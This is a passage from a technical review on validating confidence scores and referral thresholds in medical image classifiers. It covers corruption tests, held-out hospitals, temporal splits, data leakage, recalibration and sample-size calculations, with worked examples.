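Corrupting the hospital's test set cannot reveal this problem, because every corrupted copy contains the same patients, and 20% of them have the disease however severe the corruption is. A corruption test can check whether confidence falls when an image becomes less informative. Blur might reduce the likelihood ratio of image A from 36 to 4, for example, which would lower the correct probability to 0.50. A developer who expects a lower prevalence at the clinic can imitate it by removing diseased patients from the test set. Keeping all 800 healthy patients and a random 42 of the 200 diseased ones gives a prevalence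 of 5%. This works only if the diseased patients at the clinic resemble those at the hospital.

A corrupted copy also keeps the old labels, so it cannot show a change in grading practice. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 1,000 images wrong. A new clinic then grades the same images by a stricter rule and labels as diseased 50 borderline images that the classifier had confidently and correctly called healthy. The classifier now gets 90 wrong, and all 50 new errors are silent failures, even though the pixels and the confidences have not changed.

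Differences in disease prevalence may explain part of what studies describe as poor transfer between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested networks across X-ray collections. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell much more sharply than the disease AUC. The study attributes this to miscalibration between institutions. Lower prevalence would also reduce F1 without affecting the AUC, because it increases the share of false alarms among positive predictions.

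The causes usually occur together. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, trained a network to distinguish diabetic retinopathy, cataract, glaucoma and healthy eyes. It recognised all 165 retinopathy images in the internal test. In a first test on 457 external retinopathy images, it recognised none, and the highest probability of retinopathy it gave any of them was 0.17. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy cite a colour difference between the datasets and milder disease in the external images.

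Correcting the colours and averaging over six altered views of each image raised recall from zero to only 39.6%. The contribution of colour is unclear, because when both used six views, the F1 score averaged over the four classes was almost the same with the correction (0.719) as without it (0.715), a difference too small to fit that rise in recall. The share of retinopathy images also fell, from 26% in the original data to 12% in the outside data, where they came from a different dataset than the other three classes. A synthetic colour corruption might have revealed the colour problem, but it could not have reproduced a shift from advanced to milder disease.

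### What an average over corruptions hides

A benchmark average can favour a method that is worse under the conditions a clinic will meet. On the X-rays of Bungert and colleagues, dropout made every confidence score worse on darkened images and better on brightened ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises AURC by 2 points on dark images and lowers it by 3 on bright ones. If w is the share of dark images, the average change is

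2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3

A benchmark with equal numbers of both gives −0.5, which favors dropout, but dropout does worse at a clinic where more than 60% of the images are dark. Each result is correct for its own mix of images, so a larger test set or more training runs would not resolve the difference.

The choice of corruptions matters in the same way. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian both beat standard training on Mintun and colleagues' second benchmark, but most of the apparent benefit came from two of its ten corruption types. Without those two, the methods' error rates would have been 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

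Reporting each corruption separately would make such effects visible. The worst result may also be more informative than the average. Agnihotri and colleagues found that, for road scenes, performance on the worst corruption correlated slightly more strongly with performance in real bad weather than the average across corruptions did. They did not test whether this holds for confidence scores or medical images.

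### The case for corruption tests

A corrupted image shows the same patient with the same label as the original, which limits corruption tests but also makes them useful, because any change in the output comes from the corruption. After a real change of hospital, differences in patients, labels and equipment would hide a small effect of blur or noise. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy's retinal results show how hard it is to separate the causes afterwards.

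Corruption tests also take little effort to run, so a developer can repeat them after every change to the model. They can cover faults that would rarely appear in a sample from a new hospital. They work best for a fault that the hospital already knows about. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) links its seven corruptions to specific problems, such as noise from low light or sensor errors. A clinic whose retinal camera often loses focus could measure the blur in its rejected photographs and apply the same amount to its test images. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur, although that work concerned accuracy rather than uncertainty.

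A method that stays confident when blur causes errors is a poor choice for a clinic with blurred images, but it might still be a good choice for a hospital with sharp images and different patients.

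## What held-out sites and temporal splits can show before deployment

With images from several hospitals or years, a developer can test shifts that synthetic corruptions leave out, including changes in patients and labels. How the developer splits the data determines what the test can show.

| Design | Procedure | Claim it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Assign images to training or test by chance | The classifier works on more images like these | Results for new patients, later years or other hospitals |
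| Split by patient | Keep all images of a patient on one side | It works for new patients at the same hospitals | Results in later years or at other hospitals |
| Temporal split | Train on earlier patients, test on later ones | It kept working there until the test period ended | Results at a new hospital, or after the next upgrade |
| One held-out site | Train at some hospitals, test at another | It works at that hospital | How much results vary between hospitals |
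| Leave-one-site-out | Hold out each hospital in turn | This way of building a classifier gives a certain range of results at new hospitals | Results of the final network, or at hospitals unlike any in the set |
| Silent trial | Run the classifier on live patients and hide its output from staff | It works on current patients where the hospital will use it | How doctors respond to its output |

### Splits within the same hospitals

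In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue that randomly splitting the data does not make a study stronger, contrary to the common view. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients to build a reliable model or test it precisely. If the dataset is very large, the two sets are so alike that the test adds little to the results on the training data. They prefer bootstrapping, which repeats the whole model-building process on hundreds of resampled datasets and measures how much worse each model does on the original data than on the resampled data used to build it.

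Neural networks are an exception, because training one 500 times is impractical for most developers. Collins and colleagues accept a split in such cases if the training and test sets are both very large. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg considers results on the training data reliable without a split when a study has more than 100,000 patients with the outcome and fewer than 100 predictors. An image classifier has millions of weights and can memorise individual images, so it needs separate test patients however large the archive is.

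Researchers disagree about temporal splits. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022), a review of published advice, calls them a weak form of validation. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* (2025) uses a temporal split instead of cross-validation as the more realistic test, since a deployed model is always applied to patients who come after those in its training data. Collins and colleagues advise against temporal splits during development, because a model trained on the older patients may reflect outdated care, and training on the newer ones leaves only earlier patients for testing.

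Their objection applies more to the final model than to the test. A developer can run the temporal test first and then retrain on all the years, but the retrained network is not the one that passed the test.

### Hospitals held out one at a time

The result from a single held-out hospital may be unusually good or bad. Leave-one-site-out validation, which statisticians call internal-external cross-validation, repeats the test for every hospital. In each round, the developer builds the model from scratch without one hospital's data, then tests it on that data.

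Collins and colleagues describe ISARIC 4C, a model from the Covid-19 pandemic that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the United Kingdom. In each round they built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the model would rank patients about as well in another British region, but not that it is well calibrated or would work in countries with different hospitals and patients.

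Calibration can fail at a new site even when a model ranks patients well. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives two non-imaging examples. The first model, which predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, was developed on 2,188 patients from the western United States and tested on 38,642 others from the same international trial. The second, which predicts the return of breast cancer within five years, was developed on patients from Rotterdam and tested on 686 patients from a German study.

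| Measure at the new sites | Heart attack model | Breast cancer model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events (ideal: 1) | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Calibration slope (ideal: 1) | 0.72 | 1.10 |

The heart attack model predicted the right number of deaths overall but exaggerated the high risks. Where it predicted a risk above 0.3, the true risk was 0.05 to 0.3 lower. The breast cancer model had a reasonable calibration slope, but 27% more patients relapsed than it predicted. A developer would have needed both the slope and the overall ratio of observed to predicted events to catch both faults. The heart attack model's slope was below 1, but the change of site may not be the cause, because the training data included only 135 deaths and overfitting to so few cases also produces slopes below 1.

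Deep learning models also often perform worse at new sites. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review in which most models did worse on external data. Almost a quarter of the studies reported a performance drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why later patients and other hospitals are different tests

A temporal split tests a model on later data from the same hospital, so the cameras, graders and patient population differ only as much as they have changed over time. Testing Band and colleagues' retinal classifiers on a later year of American photographs would therefore probably not have revealed the ensemble's confident errors on Indian photographs.

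A temporal split can also end too early to capture a change in equipment. For the London mammography system, a split within the 2016 data used to set its threshold would have ended before the newer machines arrived. Equipment can also change overnight, as when a processing upgrade sharply raised another mammography system's recalls. Developers should list the dates of equipment and software changes and report results before and after each one, because an average over the whole test year could hide a failure that began late in the year.

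A held-out hospital may differ from the training hospitals in ways that the deployment hospital does not. In Thagaard and colleagues' pathology study, the data from the outside hospital were easier than the data from the training hospitals. In Bungert and colleagues' skin data, the confidence score that did best at the New York clinic was not the best in Barcelona.

Riley and colleagues recommend stating how closely the test patients resemble those used in development. A study tests whether the results are reproducible if the patients are similar, and whether the model works in another setting if they differ. For an image classifier, a useful comparison covers scanner models, patient ages, the share of patients with the disease, and who graded the images. A hospital that plans to use the classifier can then check which held-out site it resembles most.

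### How test data leak into development

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the model or the choice of method. It usually makes results look better than they will be at a new hospital, and most forms are easy to overlook.

*Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* (2026) warns that random splits can put very similar samples from one patient into both the training and test sets. The same can happen with images of a patient's two eyes, slices of one scan, or images from repeat visits. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of images to training and every patient has two images, about 80% of test images will come from a patient who also has an image in the training set. With four images per patient, about 99% will.

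Testing on patients who also appear in the training data can hide overconfidence. Suppose a network is right on 98% of test images from patients it saw in training, with an average confidence of 97%. On images of new patients, it is right 88% of the time, with an average confidence of 95%. If 80% of the test images come from patients seen in training, overall accuracy is 96.0% and average confidence is 96.6%. The network looks almost perfectly calibrated, although its average confidence on new patients is seven points too high.

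A developer who picks a confidence score by its results on the test site, then reports those same results, will tend to overstate its quality. Suppose five scores all have a true AURC of 0.060 at a new hospital, and each measured value varies with a standard deviation of 0.004. If these variations are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the five measured values will be about 0.055 on average, an apparent improvement due only to chance. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) recommends nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop makes the choices and an outer loop tests them on data that the inner loop never used.

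In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz and colleagues set the strength of label smoothing and entropy regularisation from in-distribution results and used the same values on all eight tasks, because a developer would not have the shifted test data in advance.

Fitting temperature scaling on labelled images from the held-out hospital makes the test too optimistic, even though the method fits only one number. Suppose a network is right on 85% of that hospital's images with an average confidence of 95%. A temperature fitted to those labels will close most of the ten-point gap, but the next hospital may have a similar gap and no labels with which to close it. Choosing a referral threshold on the test site causes the same problem.

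A developer who adjusts stain colours to match the new hospital, or recomputes a network's internal averages on the hospital's images, has also used target data, even without seeing the labels. A large pretrained model may have seen a public test set during pretraining. Hekler and Buettner (2026) warn in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* that such contamination is extremely hard to detect. Images that a hospital has never released are therefore a safer test for these models than public collections.

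According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal summary of draft American guidance, developers may clean their training data but not their test data. The restriction on test data matters particularly for referral, because cleaning could remove blurred or badly framed images, which are among those a confidence score is supposed to catch.

### Testing before and after local recalibration

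Riley and colleagues define external validation as applying a model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. Because the model is not adjusted with data from the target hospital, this test shows what a hospital can expect on the first day of use. Many hospitals could do better by collecting some labelled cases and correcting the confidence scores before they start. That is a legitimate way to deploy a classifier, but the claim is then about the corrected model, which needs to be tested on patients whose cases were not used for the correction.

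For a two-class network, a simple correction changes the predicted probability p to p′:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

The number a raises or lowers every probability, and b makes them more or less extreme. Temperature scaling sets a to zero and b to 1 divided by the temperature, so it can correct general overconfidence but cannot adjust for a disease being rarer at the new hospital.

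If only the prevalence of disease changes, the correction is to set a to the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. For example, a is −1.56 if prevalence falls from 20% to 5%. Unlike a new temperature, this correction can improve the ranking of cases for referral as well as the calibration. It requires only the two prevalences, while fitting b requires labelled images.

Collins and colleagues describe a similar correction for changes over time, called temporal recalibration. The developer estimates the effects of the predictors from all the years but the baseline risk from only the most recent period. An equivalent for images would be to train the network on data from every year and recalibrate it on data from the latest one.

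Some methods are designed to keep a model calibrated under shift without using any target data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* describes one that fits the calibration on randomly altered validation images. This method relies on corruptions even more directly than a benchmark does, since the correction works only if the alterations resemble the change at the new hospital. Another method learns to predict the right calibration temperature for each source of images. It needs validation data from several sources, and even a developer with data from five hospitals would have only five examples of a change of site.

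### A plan for five hospitals and four years

Suppose a developer has four years of retinal photographs from hospitals A to E and wants to sell a two-class classifier to a sixth. The developer first writes down the uncertainty methods to compare (softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble of five networks), a referral rate of 20%, and the main measure, which is the error rate among the 80% of cases not referred. This prevents a later switch to whichever measure looks best.

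The table shows the first round, in which E is the held-out hospital.

| Data | Hospitals A to D | Hospital E |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | Train the networks | Unused |
| Year 3, first half of patients | Choose the method, tune, fit the temperature, set the threshold | Fit the local recalibration, after the first tests |
| Year 3, second half of patients | Test on new patients | Test at a new hospital |
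| Year 4 | Test on later patients | Test at a new hospital on later patients, before and after recalibration |

The halves are random groups of patients. A patient who attended two of the hospitals, or came back in a later year, could appear in both the training and test data. The developer should link records across hospitals and leave such patients out of the main tests. Screening programmes see many returning patients, so reporting their results separately is also useful.

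To choose among the three confidence scores, the developer trains on three of the hospitals A to D, tests every score on the fourth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test site. The developer picks the score with the lowest average error among retained cases, unless it does very badly at one hospital. If two scores are nearly equal, the developer picks the one that needs less computation.

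Corruption tests for known faults belong at this stage, while the developer can still change the system. Suppose hospital B's camera often loses focus, according to its service log. The developer measures the blur in the hospital's rejected photographs and adds the same amount to the tuning images. If the blur turns 40 correct predictions into errors and the provisional threshold refers 34 of them, the other six become silent failures. The developer might then add an automatic focus check and repeat the test. Each corruption should match a fault that staff or engineers have named, and passing the test shows only that the system can cope with that fault.

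The developer trains the chosen method on all four hospitals, A to D, and then fixes the weights, image processing, temperature and threshold. The developer also trains and freezes the rejected methods to calculate the selection loss, but their test results must not change the choice. The developer runs each test once, then fits a new temperature on the first half of hospital E's year-3 patients and repeats the year-4 test at E.

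These invented results for softmax confidence from a single network show how the tests separate the effects.

| Test | Error among retained cases | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A to D, year 3 | 3.0% | 1 point |
| A to D, year 4 | 3.4% | 2 points |
| E, year 3 | 5.6% | 7 points |
| E, year 4 | 6.1% | 9 points |
| E, year 4, new temperature | 6.1% | 2 points |

Moving to hospital E adds about 2.6 points to the error rate, while one year adds less than half a point. A temporal split alone would have given an estimated error rate of 3.4%, just over half the true rate at E in year 4. The new temperature corrects most of the miscalibration but leaves the error rate unchanged, because the same patients still go to a doctor.

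The developer repeats the whole plan with each of the other hospitals held out. If different methods win in different rounds, the evidence for any one of them is weak. The amount of training is manageable because many runs can be reused across rounds. With five hospitals, there are ten training sets of three hospitals, five of four, and one of all five for the final model, which makes 16. The developer can compute all three scores from five networks trained with dropout on each set, so the plan needs 80 networks, plus any trained for tuning.

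For each hospital and year, the developer should report these results separately:

| Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Patients, share with the disease, scanner models, source of labels | How closely the site resembles the buyer's hospital |
| Accuracy and sensitivity before referral | Whether the classifier itself has become worse |
| Error AUROC | Whether wrong predictions still get lower confidence |
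| Errors and missed diseased patients among retained cases at 20% referral | The harm left after doctors have seen the referred cases |
| Share of patients below the frozen threshold | The workload for doctors |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, and calibration slope | Whether local recalibration is needed |
| Selection loss, and the result for plain softmax | Whether the choice of method mattered |

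After the last round, the developer repeats the choice with all five hospitals and trains the final model on their combined data. This network has not yet been tested on patients from any other hospital. The five rounds show how well networks built this way tend to do at a new hospital, but networks that differ only in their random starting weights can behave differently after a shift. The sixth hospital should therefore begin with a silent trial.

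### Corruption tests and repeated local validation

Many developers have data from only one hospital. Hekler and Buettner call testing at several sites the gold standard, but recommend corruption tests as an intermediate step for academic teams that can't get outside data. They say these tests cannot replace real-world validation but are better than evaluation at a single site alone.

In Bungert and colleagues' results, corrupted images usually predicted the order of the confidence scores better than ordinary test images did, but they predicted error levels poorly. A developer with data from only one hospital can therefore reasonably use corruptions to reject a fragile method, but not to tell a buyer how many patients the classifier will miss.

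In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that even real outside data is insufficient. They note that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that good results on a few of them do not guarantee good results elsewhere. They propose that every hospital test the model before using it and repeat the test regularly. The hospital would begin with its historical data, then run the model silently, and then fine-tune it on the cases collected during that silent phase.

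Their argument is strongest for models that use information about how a hospital operates. A model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be suspicious, they write, because patients and care differ so much. The case for local testing also holds for image classifiers, which don't use such information directly, because scanners, disease frequency and grading habits differ between hospitals. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

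Local validation is harder to repeat after deployment. A silent trial takes fairly little extra work in radiology or eye screening because doctors still read every image and their reports can supply labels. Once referral begins, doctors stop reading the retained cases, and silent failures occur only among those cases. To repeat the test, a hospital must therefore send a random sample of retained cases to a doctor. If it retains 10,000 cases a year and 2% of the predictions are wrong, reading a random 5% would uncover about ten of the 200 errors. Without such a sample, the hospital would learn of its silent failures only when patients came back ill.

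Fine-tuning creates a new network with new confidence scores, and the hospital can no longer test it on the cases from the silent phase. The hospital needs to freeze the fine-tuned version and continue the silent trial with later patients.

Local validation also comes too late to help a developer choose among dozens of possible methods. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) argues that the evidence should match the intended use. A model for one institution needs temporal or local validation and perhaps a silent trial, while a model for many institutions also needs tests at other sites. Under this approach, corruption tests and held-out hospitals help the developer decide what to offer, but each hospital still needs local validation to decide whether to use the model, even if the earlier results are good.

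### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. The document is still a non-binding draft, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

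The FDA draft recommends that a device's labelling describe the validation data, including the study sites, the number of cases and how experts set the correct diagnoses. It also recommends a confidence interval for every performance estimate and a breakdown of performance by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment. Manufacturers should repeat this breakdown for each operating point, meaning each threshold at which the device can run. The hospital-by-hospital results in the five-hospital plan would fit these recommendations well.

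The draft's examples of performance measures for labelling include AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. None of them measures whether low confidence identifies wrong predictions, so a manufacturer that relies on referring uncertain cases should also report the error rate among cases that are not referred. The draft also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to MedTech Dive.

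Local recalibration changes a device after authorisation. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes in advance. A manufacturer that expects to fit a new calibration temperature at every hospital could specify in such a plan the procedure, the data it needs and the test the recalibrated version must pass.

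The European Union's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk and requires an assessment before sale. Hekler and Buettner report that the instructions for use must cover known limitations, accuracy and performance for specific groups of patients. They also note that European rules require a narrow description of the intended use, which can include the type of camera and the hospital setting. A held-out site supports such a description only if its equipment and patients match those described.

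TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends reporting a model's calibration and its ability to separate patients with and without the disease, both with confidence intervals. Riley and colleagues want calibration shown as a smooth curve, because a few grouped points can hide errors at high predicted risks. The TRIPOD-Cluster extension covers studies that test a model at several hospitals in turn.

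Mansmann notes in *BMC Medicine* that TRIPOD+AI, which extends the TRIPOD guideline to machine learning, requires developers to refer to competing models and justify building a new one. For a new uncertainty method, the obvious competitor is plain softmax confidence. None of the alternatives Bungert and colleagues tested reliably beat it.

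## How many cases and sites a test needs, and whether the referral threshold carries over

The five-hospital plan gives an error rate for every hospital and year, such as 5.6% at hospital E in year 3. The precision of each estimate depends on the number of retained cases used to calculate it.

### Retained cases at one hospital

If the true error rate is p, the 95% interval around a rate measured on n retained cases extends about 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side. For a half-width of d, the developer therefore needs

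n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 753 retained cases (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²). At a referral rate of 20%, the developer has to collect about 942 cases to retain that many.

| Goal | Retained cases | All cases, at 20% referral |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a 2% error rate within 1 point | 753 | 942 |
| The same, with two images per patient | 1,130 images | 1,413 images |
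| Estimate a 4% error rate within 1 point | 1,476 | 1,845 |
| Estimate a 2% error rate within half a point | 3,012 | 3,765 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no errors occur | 300 | 375 |

The second row is larger because a classifier that misreads one of a patient's eyes often misreads the other. With m images per patient and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many images, which is 1.5 times as many for two images and a correlation of 0.5. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by combining all images from a mammography examination into one score and one outcome, and warn that treating the images as independent would make the interval too narrow.

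The last row uses a different calculation. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% limit on the error rate when no errors are seen. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, the classifier missed no diseased eye among the 293 APTOS images it retained, which is compatible with a true rate of such errors of about 1%. That limit applies only to images like those in APTOS.

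Shafie and colleagues use a stricter 99% upper confidence limit on the cancer rate among mammograms that no radiologist would read. On Canadian screening data, their model could dismiss 19.74% of 5,997 cases, or roughly 1,184, at a target of catching 98% of the 149 cancers. That target allows at most two missed cancers. If the model missed two, the observed cancer rate among dismissed cases would be 0.17%, but the upper limit would be about 0.7%.

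A test set can be large enough to measure the overall error rate precisely but too small to give precise figures for what matters most to patients, such as sensitivity. If 5% of patients have the disease, a test set of 942 cases includes only about 47 patients who have it. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring an AI system's sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per patient subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 mammography examinations.

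*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 outcome events and ideally 200 or more. For the error AUROC, the event is a wrong prediction, so a classifier that errs on 5% of cases needs 2,000 cases to produce 100 events. If the error AUROC is truly 0.80, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.05 with those 2,000 cases, and ±0.17 with 200 cases and ten errors.

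Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules of thumb only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. They simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. They advise choosing an acceptable interval width, then calculating the sample size from the performance expected at the new site. A developer who expects more errors there should use the 4% row of the table.

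### Why more patients cannot replace more hospitals

Testing more cases at hospital E gives a more precise estimate of its error rate, but can't show how much the rate varies between hospitals. To measure that variation, the developer has to test at several hospitals and separate true differences between them from sampling error, as *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* does for the AUC of risk models.

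*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* gives an approximate 95% prediction interval for performance in a new but similar setting:

μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the average over k hospitals, SE is its standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between hospitals. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With five hospitals, a mean error rate of 3%, τ of 1 point and a standard error of 0.5 points, t is 3.18 and the upper end is

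3 + 3.18 × √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 6.6%

An ordinary 95% confidence interval, 3 ± 1.96 × 0.5, would have an upper limit of about 4%. That interval is for the average across hospitals, but a buyer wants to know what to expect at its own hospital.

One would expect these figures from about 1,160 retained cases per hospital. The table shows how the upper end changes with the size of the test if the mean and τ stay the same.

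| Hospitals | Retained cases at each | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,160 | 18% |
| 5 | 1,160 | 6.6% |
| 5 | Unlimited | 6.5% |
| 10 | 1,160 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 1,160 | 5.2% |

Adding five more hospitals would lower the upper end of the interval by 1.2 points, while adding unlimited patients at the same five hospitals would lower it by only 0.1. With two hospitals, the formula gives no interval.

Using the t distribution is partly a convention. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc allowance for not knowing τ exactly. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, which would put the upper end for five hospitals at 6.1%.

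A bigger problem is that the lower end of the five-hospital interval is −0.6%, which is impossible for an error rate. The formula assumes that true rates follow a bell curve across hospitals, but rates near zero usually have a longer upper tail. The usual remedy is to replace each rate p with its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), calculate the interval, and convert its ends back to rates. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a medical review, did this because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Error rates among retained cases are nearly always below 0.2, so the logit scale should be the default for them.

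An approximate conversion of the five-hospital example to the logit scale gives an interval from 0.9% to 9.5%. The upper end is therefore much less certain than a reader would assume from "6.6%", and five hospitals are too few to check which scale fits better. A hospital with no errors has no finite logit, so the analyst needs a small correction or a model that works directly with the error counts.

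### Comparing two methods on the same patients

A comparison of two uncertainty methods should test both on the same patients, because many errors are hard for either method to catch. In a hypothetical test of a classifier on 1,000 patients with 20% referral, method A leaves 20 errors among its 800 retained cases and method B leaves 26 among its 800. Both methods miss the same 16 errors, while only A misses another 4 and only B misses another 10.

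The difference in error rate is 0.75 points. Its standard error would be about 0.84 points if the two results came from separate groups of patients. Because they came from the same patients, the 16 shared errors cancel out and the standard error falls to about 0.47. The 95% interval still runs from −0.2 to 1.7 points, so this test does not show that A is better. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 2,400 retained cases, three times as many as this test had. *powerROC* (2025), a web tool for planning validation studies, notes that most available tools neglect sample sizes for comparing two models.

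For AURC or the error AUROC, the analyst can get the interval from about 2,000 bootstrap repetitions. Each repetition should keep all of a patient's images together, draw one of the repeated training runs for each method, and reapply the 20% referral rate if the measure needs one. Two methods that share a trained network should also share the training run drawn. The middle 95% of the differences between the methods gives the interval, and the analyst can also report how often a method ranked first, for example that A did so in 88% of repetitions. With only three or five runs per method, the bootstrap will still understate the variation from training, so the analyst should also report the results of each run. For a claim about new hospitals, the analyst should also show the difference at each site.

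*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* shows how pairing can help detect a small difference. An ensemble scored by softmax probability had an AURC of 0.0310, and its members averaged 0.0324. The interval for the ensemble's AURC alone, 0.0273 to 0.0349, contains both values, but the interval for the paired difference, 0.0012 to 0.0017, excludes zero. The paired interval is probably too narrow because it comes from resampling only five differences, one per fold. The dataset also had no patient identifiers, so the study could not keep each patient's images together.

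The comparison should also hold the workload constant. The RETFound study notes that an ordinary classifier can eliminate missed disease by lowering its threshold for calling an eye diseased, though this causes more false alarms. An uncertainty method deserves credit only if it does better when the comparison counts missed disease, false alarms and cases sent to doctors together.

### Whether the referral threshold carries over

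Most of these comparisons fix the referral rate, as Band and colleagues did in their retinal benchmark. A clinic that sees patients one at a time can't rank them against patients who have not arrived yet, so it needs a threshold on the uncertainty score.

The same threshold can refer very different shares of patients even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose uncertainty scores are normally distributed at the development hospital and the threshold refers the top 20%. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold refers 37%. If the camera lowers every score by as much, it refers 9%. The order of the patients, and therefore the error AUROC, is the same in all three cases.

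Jaeger and colleagues tested a threshold under corruption in their FD-Shifts study. They used CIFAR-100 photographs and ConfidNet, and chose the threshold on validation images with an algorithm that retains as many cases as possible subject to

P(error rate among retained cases > 15%) < δ

A smaller δ gives a more cautious threshold. On ordinary test images, the error rate hardly exceeded the 15% target. As the corruptions became stronger, the guarantees began to fail, but the more cautious thresholds held for longer. This is expected because δ covers only bad luck in drawing the validation images, not changes in the images themselves. A developer can use such a corruption test to see how much safety margin a threshold has, but the experiment covers only one score on everyday photographs.

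The thyroid study measured the same thing on real clinical data. Its policy sends an image to a radiologist if the ensemble's members disagree too much or if the probability of cancer is intermediate. With thresholds set to let 80% of images pass the disagreement check, radiologists would have reviewed 31.1% of images from the original dataset and 63.0% of those from the outside dataset. A stricter version, meant to pass 50%, passed only 20.5%.

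The extra referrals were partly justified, because accuracy before referral fell from 88.8% to 66.8%. With a fixed referral rate, the system would have decided more of the cases it got wrong. But doubling the referral workload did not make the remaining decisions safe. Under the 80% policy, the system recommended a biopsy for 221 outside images, about 83 of which showed benign nodules. It advised against biopsy for only six images, all benign. Having no errors in six cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 39%.

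Thresholds carried over better in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues, 2022), which trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer on tissue slides and set thresholds on Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty using only the training data. Across networks trained on different amounts of data, the thresholds flagged 6% to 21% of slides as uncertain in internal tests and 5% to 29% of patients at the Mayo Clinic. On a second outside dataset, the range was 0% to 34%, and the network trained on all the data was 85.3% accurate overall and 97.5% accurate on high-confidence cases.

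On tumours from other organs, the network set aside 34% of squamous cell cancers and 41% of adenocarcinomas, and was right on 99.8% and 95.2% of the rest, respectively. Another 4,015 tumours belonged to neither type. The threshold excluded 78.5% of them, but the network confidently misdiagnosed the other 862 as one of the two types.

Neither a fixed uncertainty threshold nor a fixed referral rate is safe by itself. A fixed threshold sends more patients to doctors when images get harder, but if a new scanner makes the network overconfident, referrals fall when they should rise. A fixed rate keeps the workload predictable and is unaffected when all scores rise or fall together, but it refers the same share of patients even when more cases are difficult.

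Maganti compared two ways of referring uncertain pixels in retinal photographs. With dropout uncertainty, a fixed threshold referred 33.4% of pixels and reduced the error rate by 26.5%, while referring the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image reduced it by 42.4%. This is weak evidence for a clinic because the test used only 20 images and referred pixels instead of patients.

### Setting the threshold again on local data

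A hospital can restore a 20% referral rate without labels by running the classifier on its own recent cases and setting the threshold so that the least confident fifth are referred. With 400 cases, the true referral rate will usually be between 16% and 24%. The hospital still won't know the error rate among the cases it doesn't refer.

A site needs labelled cases to set a referral threshold that meets an error target. The upper confidence limit on the error rate, not just the observed rate, should meet the target. For a 2% target, that means no errors in 150 retained cases or no more than three in about 390. The site then has to check the new threshold on different patients.

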